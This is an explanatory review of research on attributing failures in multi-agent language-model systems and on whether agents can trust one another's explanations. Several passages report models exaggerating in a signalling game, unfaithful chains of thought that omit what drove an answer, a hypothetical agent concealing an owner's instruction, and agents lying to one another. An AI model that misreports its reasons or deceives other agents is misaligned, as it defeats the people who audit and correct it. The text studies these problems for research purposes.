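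Another reply is to also report the interaction between agents. In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined an index that compares what two agents add together with what they add separately. For the cabinet it is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10, and for the parcels it is 10 − 5 − 5 = 0. In the team that moved the bed, the index averages the cases with and without the third robot. B and C achieve nothing without A, so their interaction is then 0. With A, each adds 1 alone, but together they also add only 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The average is −1/2, and the minus sign means B and C can replace each other. For A and B the index is +1/2, because they need each other when C is away.

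Reporting the effect of each pair of agents makes an explanation longer. A team of 20 has 190 pairs, and some effects depend on three or more agents. Degrees of responsibility don't have to be divided among the agents, so the two robots carrying the cabinet each get 1, but they don't help when someone has to split a reward.

### Which agent broke the run?

A team of language-model agents might include a planner, a web searcher, a programmer and a checker, which exchange messages until one of them gives an answer. If the answer is wrong, a developer wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution.

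In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs for testing methods of failure attribution. The tasks were questions for general AI assistants. Software assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 runs average about 52 steps and come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. Experts read the logs and discussed them until they agreed on which agent and step were at fault.

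Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state the benchmark's rule formally. Let *τ*<sub>i</sub> be the run as it would have continued if someone had corrected step *i*, and let *Z* be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The decisive step is

*i*\* = min {*i* : *Z*(*τ*<sub>i</sub>) = 0},

the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. The agent that took this step gets all the blame. Robots B and C were equally responsible for the bed that didn't move, but this rule would blame whichever had the first chance to act. If a run contains two mistakes and either would have ruined it, correcting one isn't enough, and no step meets the definition.

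The first methods used a language model to find which agent made the mistake and at which step. The model either read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly picked the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Judging one step at a time was best for finding the step, but averaged only 14.2%.

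### The best scores of 2026

Newer models and methods do much better. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, finds where the failure became visible and traces the information behind it backwards through the log. It then works forwards to see where errors entered, spread or disappeared, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four possible causes. A language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure, but the method doesn't rerun the task to check.

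*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) instead shortens what the model has to read. Its software starts from the final answer and follows hand-offs between agents, as well as distinctive content that recurs, such as a number that appears in two messages. It keeps these steps in detail, replaces repeated text with references and adds a brief overview of the whole run. In one comparison, a model named the right step 46.7% of the time with this digest and 39.1% with the full log.

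In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what current models can do with a direct prompt. The table compares some of the strongest results, including one for RAFFLES, an earlier method that Luo and colleagues reran with a newer model.

| Source | Method and model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
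|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | EMFA, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.3% | 54.8% | 62.1% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
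| Zheng and colleagues | Direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task, which developers often don't have, but Liao and colleagues did not. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark. If those were the logs used, the best score for finding the step in long logs, 39.3%, is 11 out of 28, and one fewer correct answer would put it just below RAFFLES. Still, the table suggests that a strong model with a direct prompt now roughly matches the specialised methods, whose main advantage may be that they are cheaper to run. On 1,140 longer runs from another benchmark (LongRCA), CoLFA used about a tenth as much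 text as the most accurate competing method.

Those longer runs average 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact step in at most 23.6% of them and came within five steps in 36.2%. Luo and colleagues used only small, fast models for this test, so a stronger model might do better. But *CatchBench* (2026), another benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed the decisive step in about half of the benchmark's failed runs.

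Models may contain more information about a failure than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple statistical test, called a linear probe, to find the faulty step from the numbers inside a small model as it read the log. With one Qwen model, the probe found the step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples that the prompted model never saw. Zheng and colleagues also altered the model's internal signals so that more of this information reached its answer, which raised its score to 30.2%.

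### Is there a single culprit?

Some of the apparent skill may come from patterns in the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests rules that ignore what the agents wrote. On Who&When's short logs, always blaming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. On the long logs, always blaming the last step is right about 12% of the time, more often than the best of the original methods. The 2026 scores in the table are well above both of these rates.

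In another set of logs, from single agents handling customer requests, blaming the last step matched the label in up to 96% of cases. Most of those agents had given up while the task was still possible, and by convention the label marked the point where they stopped. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 of them (11.1%) contained an action that had put the goal out of reach. The proportion varied widely, and in one set of telecom tasks it was 87.4%. When an agent gives up on a task that is still possible, the earlier steps were all recoverable, so asking why the agent stopped makes more sense than searching for a fatal action.

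Experts also disagree about what counts as a mistake. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experienced AI engineers marked every step they considered faulty in 289 failed runs. All three agreed on 16.2% of the steps that anyone had marked, two agreed on another 27.8%, and only one engineer marked each of the remaining 56.1%. In the paper's example, one reader thinks the team of agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write code, so they find fault with different steps.

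In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and score models on how well they reproduce that ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 for automatically assembled teams and 0.44 for hand-designed ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies worked better. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models by accepting only one answer.

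That conclusion is slightly too strong. Marking every fault is a different task from choosing the one that decided the outcome, and experts who disagree about minor faults might still agree on the decisive one. But the ranking is useful to developers, who can start with the step everyone thinks is wrong.

Researchers can also avoid disputed labels by causing the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replayed the start of successful runs exactly, then introduced a mistake, producing 12,326 failed runs with a known starting point for the failure. Introduced mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves, so high scores on such runs wouldn't guarantee good results in practice.

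### Faults in the team's design

Sometimes the fault lies with whoever set up the team. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by kind rather than by who caused them, and sorts 14 kinds into three groups. The first group covers flaws in system design, such as agents that don't know when to stop. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as when one ignores another's message or withholds something the other needs. The third covers problems with checking, such as when a team ends its work early or verifies it badly.

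The collection behind the taxonomy has more than 1,600 logs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, concludes from it that poor coordination and poor design do as much harm as the errors of individual models. The systems in the original study are now old, and newer models probably make fewer individual errors, but that alone wouldn't fix a team in which nobody is assigned to check the answer.

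Who&When has no label for this kind of fault. Suppose a developer tells a checking agent to confirm that a program runs, but not that it gives the right result. The program runs, the checker approves it, and the answer is wrong. Under the benchmark's rule, the blame would probably fall on the programming agent for its bug, or perhaps on the checker. The developer could give either agent a better model and still have a team that doesn't check its results. The taxonomy would help the developer notice the missing check, but it classifies whole runs and doesn't identify the step where things went wrong, so the two complement each other.

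There is some evidence that attribution helps teams improve. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang et al. (2026; not the group that made Who&When) trained a small model to trace failures and gave its feedback to existing teams of agents, whose performance then improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. Luo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting the steps that CoLFA identifies makes the next run succeed.

### Tools for people who repair agent teams

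Developers are no longer the only people who set up teams of agents. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people at a multinational company about how they improve these teams. Seven were developers, and two were specialists in other subjects with little AI expertise. Interviewees found the logs hard to read and the tools slow to learn. One sometimes waited ten minutes to see whether a correction had worked. Another asked, "Which agent should get what credit for this particular task?", and said that nobody knew the answer yet.

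XAgen turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools that lights up during the run. A language model compares each task's output with its goal, scores it and explains the score. A ring around each part of the chart shows that part's success rate over time. Users can comment on an output or change an agent's instructions in the same window, and the language model uses their comments in later runs.

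Eight people from the company tried XAgen on two teams that the researchers had deliberately set up badly. One team designed a web page and the other summarized earlier research. The participants also used ordinary logs with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool, and rated XAgen higher for understanding, ease of use, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked XAgen's flowchart best. They got the least from the comments, partly because 20 minutes was too short to try many changes.

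Wang and colleagues measured only opinions. They plan to test whether people find errors faster and correct them more accurately. This matters because the language model that judges the outputs can be wrong, and some participants copied its explanations straight into an agent's instructions. If it had blamed the wrong agent, they would have changed one that was working properly, and the flowchart would have made the mistake look justified.

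Large companies have the more basic problem of knowing what agents they have. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed 10 AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. Some companies had thousands of agents, many of them built by employees without technical training. The interviewees were less interested in how a model reaches its output than in what each agent did, who owned it and what it could access.

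One interviewee, who works in healthcare, described how an agent can pass on its creator's access rights. An employee who is allowed to see patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't. The colleague can now see the records through the agent. If the records leak, the colleague who asked, the employee who shared the agent and the company that let it inherit those rights all contributed. A log of the agent's messages wouldn't be enough to divide the blame, because it might not record whose permissions the agent was using.

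The specialists wanted a register of all agents, with a card for each one listing its owner, abilities, permissions and connections. They also wanted maps of which agents depend on which, and a record of the steps and circumstances behind each decision. In the survey, 76.1% of executives rated audit trails of agents' logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automatic safeguards that block agents from breaking policy. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and their agent card is an untested prototype. The figures are evidence that executives want such records, but not that the records would be enough to determine who was at fault.

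### Records that make blame traceable

Every method of attribution depends on what the log contains. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen et al., 2026) compared complete logs with partial ones that lacked some of the agents' inputs. Complete logs improved attribution accuracy by up to 76.5%. An agent that gives a wrong answer may have reasoned badly or received bad information, and it's often hard to tell which from its output alone.

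A provenance record shows where each piece of information came from and how it was changed. Suppose a searching agent finds a page that gives a town's population in 2019. A summarising agent drops the year, and a writing agent presents the number as current. With a good record, a developer can trace the false sentence back to the summary and then to the page, and see that the summarising agent introduced the error because the year is on the page but missing from the summary. With only the final text and the writing agent's messages, the writing agent would appear to be at fault.

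The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It includes a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of the tools it used, and hashes of its evidence. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. An investigator can therefore check whether the archived page matches the hash the agent recorded at the time. Raza and colleagues haven't tested the packet in a working system, and they list the provenance of information from tools and the coordination of several agents among the main research gaps.

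A hash can't prove that the agent read the page correctly or that the page influenced its answer. The record also can't show whether the writer would have included the year if the summary had. If the writer would have left it out anyway, correcting the summary wouldn't have fixed the article, and by Who&When's rule the summary wasn't the decisive step. To find out, the developer would have to add the year back to the summary and rerun the writer, preferably several times because language models can respond differently to the same input. A provenance record makes this experiment possible by preserving exactly what the writer received.

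Keeping complete records also creates problems. A complete record of the agent with access to patient data would contain patient data, so anyone investigating a leak would also need permission to see that data. Records are harder to combine when agents belong to different organisations. For example, an investigator could trace a nurse's lost shifts through both the hospital's scheduling agent and the staffing agency's only if the two organisations labelled the same offer in the same way and agreed in advance on what the investigator may see.

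## Whether agents can rely on one another's explanations

A complete log can later show that an explanation was false, but an agent that has to act at once usually has only the explanation. The explaining agent may benefit from misleading it, or may not know its own reasons. The privacy-limited dialogues between Belle and Cadence assumed that nobody lies, so they don't show how much an agent should trust a reason when the other might be lying.

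### When words cost nothing

Suppose Robot E, which belongs to another company, meets Robot A in the hospital corridor. Only E knows the urgency of its delivery, *m*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. E sends a message, and A then decides how much priority, *y*, to give E. A wants *y* to equal *m*, but E wants it to equal *m* + 0.1 because E's owner cares a little more about its own deliveries. Each robot's loss is the square of the difference between *y* and the value it wants.

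The robots are playing a version of the game that Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Sending a message doesn't itself lower E's payoff, A can't check the messages, and the extra 0.1 is E's bias, *b*.

E can't credibly report exact numbers in this game. If A believed every number, E would report 0.6 when the urgency *m* was 0.5. A would learn to subtract 0.1, so E would add 0.2, and so on. E can still truthfully report which of a few wide ranges *m* lies in, because exaggerating by a whole range would usually get it more priority than it wants.

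Suppose E has two messages, "low" for an urgency below *a* and "high" for the rest. A's best response is the middle of the range, so it gives priority *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. If E's urgency is exactly *a*, both messages must suit it equally well, or it would pay to move the boundary. E then wants *a* + 0.1, which must lie halfway between A's two responses:

*a* + 0.1 = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = 1/4 + *a*/2.

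This gives *a* = 0.3, and A responds with 0.15 or 0.65. If E's urgency is 0.25, E wants a response of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so E truthfully sends "low".

A third message would need a third range, which doesn't fit. In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Jiang (2025) derives from the same condition that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would have to be more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8 long, and together they would exceed the available length of 1. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't fit, and A learns nothing from E's messages.

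With two messages, A's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing. E's average loss is 0.041, but it would lose only 0.01 each time if it could commit to telling the truth. Adding reasons that A can't check doesn't reduce E's loss. E could say "A surgeon is waiting for this" instead of "high", but it could say so just as easily with a load of towels.

### Language models exaggerate openly

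Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models E's part in this game and collected 39,569 messages. They left one model out of the averages because it often broke the required format. The others mostly stated the true number plus their bias instead of giving a range. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

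The models averaged 0.82 with a bias of 0.12, on a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything). The most informative strategy that rational players could sustain scores 0.18. The models were almost as open when told to maximise their own payoff as when told to be honest.

A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value. The simulated receiver in this study learned to do this from the sender's other messages, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. An agent that meets such a model for the first time might accept its number as accurate.

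A prompt can also change how open the models are. When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, included a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages. The older models did so in at most 0.5%. A company could probably make its negotiator more evasive by rewriting the prompt.

### When the receiver can check

Now suppose E carries a label stating its urgency, which it can show or hide but can't alter. A will then treat silence as a bad sign, as the passenger did with Zar and colleagues' taxi app. Every robot except the least urgent therefore does best to show its label. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the general argument in 1981.

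Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind this result. Several of them often fail between agents:

- **Showing evidence is free.** Suppose it costs E 0.1, and E's benefit equals A's estimate of its urgency. If every robot below some level *x* stays silent, A's estimate for silent robots is *x*/2. A robot exactly at *x* is indifferent when *x* − 0.1 = *x*/2, so *x* = 0.2, and the least urgent fifth stay silent.
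- **The sender has the evidence.** If some robots have no label, silence may be innocent, and a robot with a trivial load can hide among them.
- **The receiver draws the right conclusion from silence.** People often don't. Restaurants in the United States seldom displayed their hygiene reports until regulators made them.

Compulsory disclosure can discourage the collection of information. In Dranove and Jin's example, a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them. An agent that must hand over its log likewise has a reason to log less.

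An agent can also mislead with true evidence by choosing which evidence to show. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has the lower lifetime cost. A careful buyer would wonder whether the salesman has other charts that favor different models.

In most explanations, the receiver can check only some of the claims. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game called MixTalk to study this and had five language models play both sender and receiver in hiring, insurance and used-car sales. Senders paid for each claim and received a penalty if a reliable check exposed a lie. Receivers had a limited budget for checking.

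Models that were good at persuading were often worse at judging, and vice versa. In one illustration, an insurance claim includes a lab test and a diagnosis but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The receiving agent notices the gap but wrongly associates it with severe illness, and assesses the claim too generously. A receiver therefore has to interpret an omission correctly as well as notice it. Receivers did better with a written playbook that the researchers had drawn from the most successful earlier games.

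### Auditing part of an explanation

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) propose that agents put the checkable part of an explanation in a fixed form, so that others can audit it cheaply. An explanation is a pair *r* = (*c*, *t*), where *c* is a set of structured claims and *t* is a short text. In their experiment, two agents run by GPT-4.1 play a trader and a risk manager:

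1. The trader proposes a trade and makes four claims: what the trade is for, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price movements is within bounds, and how confident the trader is.
2. With probability *q*, the manager audits the proposal. It checks *B* of the four claims, chosen at random, against the true figures.
3. The manager accepts the trade if the audit passes and rejects it if the audit fails. Without an audit, it decides from the structured claims. If a trade comes without claims, it accepts only one that is comfortably inside the limits.

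Each setting had five runs of 200 trades. About half the trades were borderline, meaning they obeyed the rules but came within 8% of a limit. When the trader made claims, the manager approved more than 96% of borderline trades, however often it audited. When the trader made no claims, the approval rate fell from about 9% without audits to zero when the manager audited everything. The table gives the two agents' average joint payoff from borderline trades.

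| Chance of an audit | With claims | Without claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 |

In every reported setting, at most 1.2% of the trades the manager accepted broke the rules. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of an audit keeps the trader honest, but their figures don't support that, because the payoff with claims was highest when there were no audits.

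Their own formula points the same way. Suppose a trader gains *V* if a forbidden trade gets through and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. If false claims take as much effort to write as true ones, lying stops paying only when the chance of detection is at least

*V* / (*V* + *L*).

In the standard setting, a trader gains 1 (*V*) from a lie that goes uncaught and loses 2 (*L*) from one that is caught, so the manager has to catch a third of all lies to remove the average profit from lying. It audits only 30% of trades, so a trader that lied every time would still gain an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 per trade. When Bańka and Chudziak raised *V* to 2 and cut *L* to 1, the manager would have had to catch two thirds of lies, yet only 0.4% of accepted trades broke the rules.

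The spot-check results are even harder to explain by deterrence. When the manager checked one claim per audit, no audit failed, and 0.6% of accepted trades broke the rules. A trader with one false claim would have a 7.5% chance of being caught (0.3 × 1/4), so the penalty would have to be more than 12 times the gain to deter it. GPT-4.1 may have been fairly honest without any threat, much as the senders in *Truthful AI Advisors* were open without one.

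Silent traders fail partly by design, because the manager's rule rejects borderline trades that come without claims. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test a trader that explained itself in ordinary prose, so the benefit might come from the extra information rather than its structure. Their audits are also always correct, and the agents never build up a reputation. The experiment does show that claims in a fixed form, at about 18 words each, can lead a cautious receiver to accept good proposals it would otherwise reject. Testing the audits would require a trader that actually lies when it benefits from lying.

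### Do exchanged reasons improve group answers?

Agents' explanations should be most useful to one another when they share a goal, because they then have no motive to mislead. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again, usually for two or more rounds. The majority answer becomes the group's answer. Groups often outperform single models this way, but the gain might come from voting alone.

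Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a vote on the answers agents gave before reading one another's. They tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The debates had two rounds, and every agent saw all the responses.

| Task | Qwen: alone | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: alone | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
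|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| School maths problems | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
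| Judging which reply people prefer | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

Voting did better than debate on average with both models, but much of its lead came from the two mathematical tasks. Without them, debate was 1.3 points ahead of voting with Qwen and 1.4 points behind with Llama. In arithmetic, Qwen agents gave fewer correct answers after debating than a single agent gave alone. Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds of debate to 70.5% after five.

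Choi and colleagues also prove that debate doesn't raise an agent's expected accuracy in their model, which treats an agent's belief as a bag of tokens. Suppose an agent holds three tokens for the right answer and two for wrong ones, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It sees five answers and adds a token for each. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the agent adds three right tokens and two wrong ones on average, so its expected accuracy stays at 60%. A particular debate may raise or lower the agent's accuracy, but these changes average out to zero.

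The proof is little help in judging the effect of reasons, because an agent in this model adds one token for an answer whether it comes with a flawless calculation or no explanation at all. A real agent could read the calculation, find the error in its own and permanently change its answer. Better evidence comes from the real agents, whose responses could include their reasoning. Their average accuracy also stayed nearly flat from round to round.

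Agents can reach a correct answer during a debate and then abandon it. When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any correct answer they reached, Qwen's average after five rounds was 82.9%. That figure overstates the benefit of debate, because even an agent that guessed at random would improve if it had to keep its correct guesses. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the majority, a rule that needs no answer key, the average was 75.2%, still below a plain vote.

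Work from 2026 mostly suggests that agents gain little from reading one another's explanations. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses that cancel out. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that rechecked their own work in isolation did better than agents that read one another's answers, confidence ratings and reasons, along with a warning that these might be wrong. One likely cause, described in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), is that agents drop a correct answer to join a mistaken majority.

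These experiments test the exchange of reasons under conditions where it is least useful. The agents are often copies of one model and all start with the same question, so another agent's argument seldom contains anything an agent couldn't have produced itself. By contrast, the home-improvement agents of Parsons and colleagues reached a deal because one knew something about screws that the other didn't. Choi and colleagues gave agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and two rounds of debate then scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote. But a role in a prompt doesn't give an agent new facts. A more direct test would split the facts among the agents and compare groups that exchange only answers with groups that also exchange reasons.

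### Do models report their real reasons?

A language model can give a false account of its reasons without any motive to deceive. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by changing the prompt in a way that may influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the question or reordered the multiple-choice options. The models' answers changed, but their stated reasoning didn't mention the suggestion or the order.

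The same could happen in the corridor. If E's owner has added "our deliveries come first" to its instructions, E may refuse to give way and write a sensible explanation about urgency without mentioning the instruction.

Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. Reviews from 2026 contradict each other about how model size affected the results. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes larger models' reasoning as generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes it as less faithful. The original study found less faithful reasoning in larger models on most of its tasks.

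Newer models do better on some of these tests but don't pass them all. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the comparison covered only one kind of planted hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work from 2026 in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't solve the task without it. If so, a long calculation deserves more trust than a paragraph explaining a choice the model could have made without writing out its reasoning.

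An agent usually receives only another agent's final message, not the reasoning behind it. *Lie to Me* mentions research in which models' internal reasoning seemed more faithful than their visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same divergence in open-weight reasoning models. An agent that relies on the message may therefore get the less reliable account.

The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that one agent could use to check another's explanation. The tester changes the factor that the model called decisive and asks the model again. If agent B says that it yielded because agent A was carrying samples, A can ask what B would do if A were carrying towels. If B would still yield, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The paper proposes training models on such tests so that their reasons match their behaviour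 more often. The test is less useful against a deceptive agent, which can also lie about what it would do, so A would have to observe how B behaves when A is carrying towels.

How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what the receiver wants to know. If Car A reports a pedestrian on the crosswalk, Car B needs to know whether somebody is there, not whether that is why A braked. Similarly, a valid proof is still valid if the model guessed the answer before writing it. Faithfulness matters more when an agent explains its own habits, because the receiver needs the real reason to predict what the agent will do, as with B's battery rule.

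### Believe, check or ignore

An agent can reasonably believe an explanation without checking it if the explainer has the same goal, is in a position to know and has been right before. It can also believe a rival that would expect to lose more than it gained by lying. In other cases, it has to weigh the effort of checking against the harm a mistake would do.

Suppose E says that it is carrying blood for an operation. If that is false, A loses three minutes by giving way. A can check by scanning E's label, which takes one minute. If A thinks that one such claim in five is false, it would lose 0.6 minutes on average by believing E, so the scan isn't worth the time. If A thinks that half of them are false, it would lose 1.5 minutes on average, so it should scan.

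That calculation treats the number of lies as fixed, but if A never scans, E can lie at every meeting. Suppose a successful lie saves E three minutes, and the hospital sends any robot that A catches to the back of a queue, which delays it by 12 minutes. By the formula *V* / (*V* + *L*), A then needs to catch one lie in five to deter E. A could do this by scanning a random fifth of E's claims, which would take an average of 12 seconds per meeting. Some checks are worth making because they discourage later lies, even when they take more time than they save at that meeting.

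The easiest way to check an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is often to compare it with what the agent does next. A can record what B's battery rule predicts for the next ten meetings and stop relying on the rule if B keeps breaking it. This works even if B's explanation is mistaken rather than deceptive.

An agent should ignore an explanation it would have received whether or not it was true. A is in this position when the explanation comes from a robot with a bias of 0.25 or more. An agent can also ignore an explanation that wouldn't change what it does.

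Doubting an honest agent can also do harm. The 2026 study *Four Bridges* measures deception with a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn three others. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, many of the others still doubted it, including 84% of those run by Claude Opus 5 and 65% of those run by GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the agents that voiced doubt, 44% entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the rest. Among agents run by Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%.

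The agents that doubted the warning may have been reasonable to do so, because the standard version of the game doesn't tell them that one player has this knowledge. But they were wrong to enter the room just because they doubted it. If an agent loses 1 point for avoiding a room and 100 for dying, it should stay out whenever the danger is more than 1% likely given the warning, even if it thinks the warning is probably a lie.

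## What the surveys found and why research has lagged

Researchers often describe explainability in multi-agent systems as under-explored. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), an overview written at the telecoms company Ericsson, makes this claim and cites three papers of three to five pages each, including the one by Kraus and colleagues about the shared taxi. The overview doesn't count publications, and it says that it isn't a systematic review. The claim may be true, but it needs better evidence.

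### Sixty-two papers from ten years

Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed research on explainable agents and robots in 2019. They searched three databases and Google Scholar for phrases such as "explainable multi-agent systems", "understandable robot" and "agent teamwork" together with "explanation". They collected 303 papers and kept 62, published between 2009 and 2018. To qualify, a paper had to present original work on agents or robots that pursue goals, and the agent had to communicate its explanation, whether in words, pictures, movements or coloured lights. This ruled out robots that avoid the need for explanations by doing what people expect.

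Almost all of the 62 papers dealt with explanations for people. The review gives no exact figure, but it divides the papers among four research areas: human-agent interaction, human-agent collaboration, human-robot interaction and human-robot collaboration. The totals for these areas add up to 62, so there was no separate area for papers about robots explaining themselves to each other.

The quality of the work was mixed. Researchers tested explanations on users in 59% of the papers and did no evaluation in 32%. Thirty-nine papers drew on no theory of explanation. Most of the others used folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining actions by beliefs and desires, or theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. At least two reviewers graded each paper, and they rated the results as good in 12 and poor in 27.

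Thirty of the 62 papers came out in 2017 and 2018, and only one in 2014. The review therefore describes the field when it had barely started, before anyone was building teams of language-model agents.

### Larger counts from 2026

The position paper *Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods* (2026), from the machine-learning conference ICML, analyses 2,381 papers on multi-agent systems published at leading machine-learning venues between 2021 and 2025. According to the analysis, 65% don't specify a stakeholder, someone who needs the explanation. It also found that 76% set no quantitative bounds for evaluation, such as how accurate an explanation must be, and 99% ignore auditability, whether anyone could check the explanation later.

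The last figure may overstate the problem, because many papers on multi-agent systems are about training agents to win a game or share a task. If the percentages cover all 2,381 papers, the ones counted as failures include many that were never meant to explain anything.

Some of the same faults are common in explainability research on single models. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with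 88% of them.

Woodgate and colleagues reviewed work on agents specifically. In August 2025, they searched a university library, the ACM's digital library and Google Scholar for "agent" or "multi-agent" combined with words beginning "interpret", "expla" or "transpar". They read the titles on the first five pages of results from each, kept peer-reviewed work from a list of journals and conferences, and followed its citations. They don't give a total number of papers, so their review is better evidence of what researchers have tried than of how much research exists.

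They list seven gaps. Existing tools mostly explain single decisions, but the robots in the hospital corridor meet every day and learn what to expect of one another. Explanations rarely suit a whole group of recipients, or the different needs of a nurse and an engineer. Few agents explain themselves unprompted, as B might if it noticed that A was about to misread its behaviour. Few let the recipient steer the explanation with follow-up questions. The last two gaps concern moral decisions, which people judge by conflicting standards, and norms, which can change what needs explaining and can change once agents explain them.

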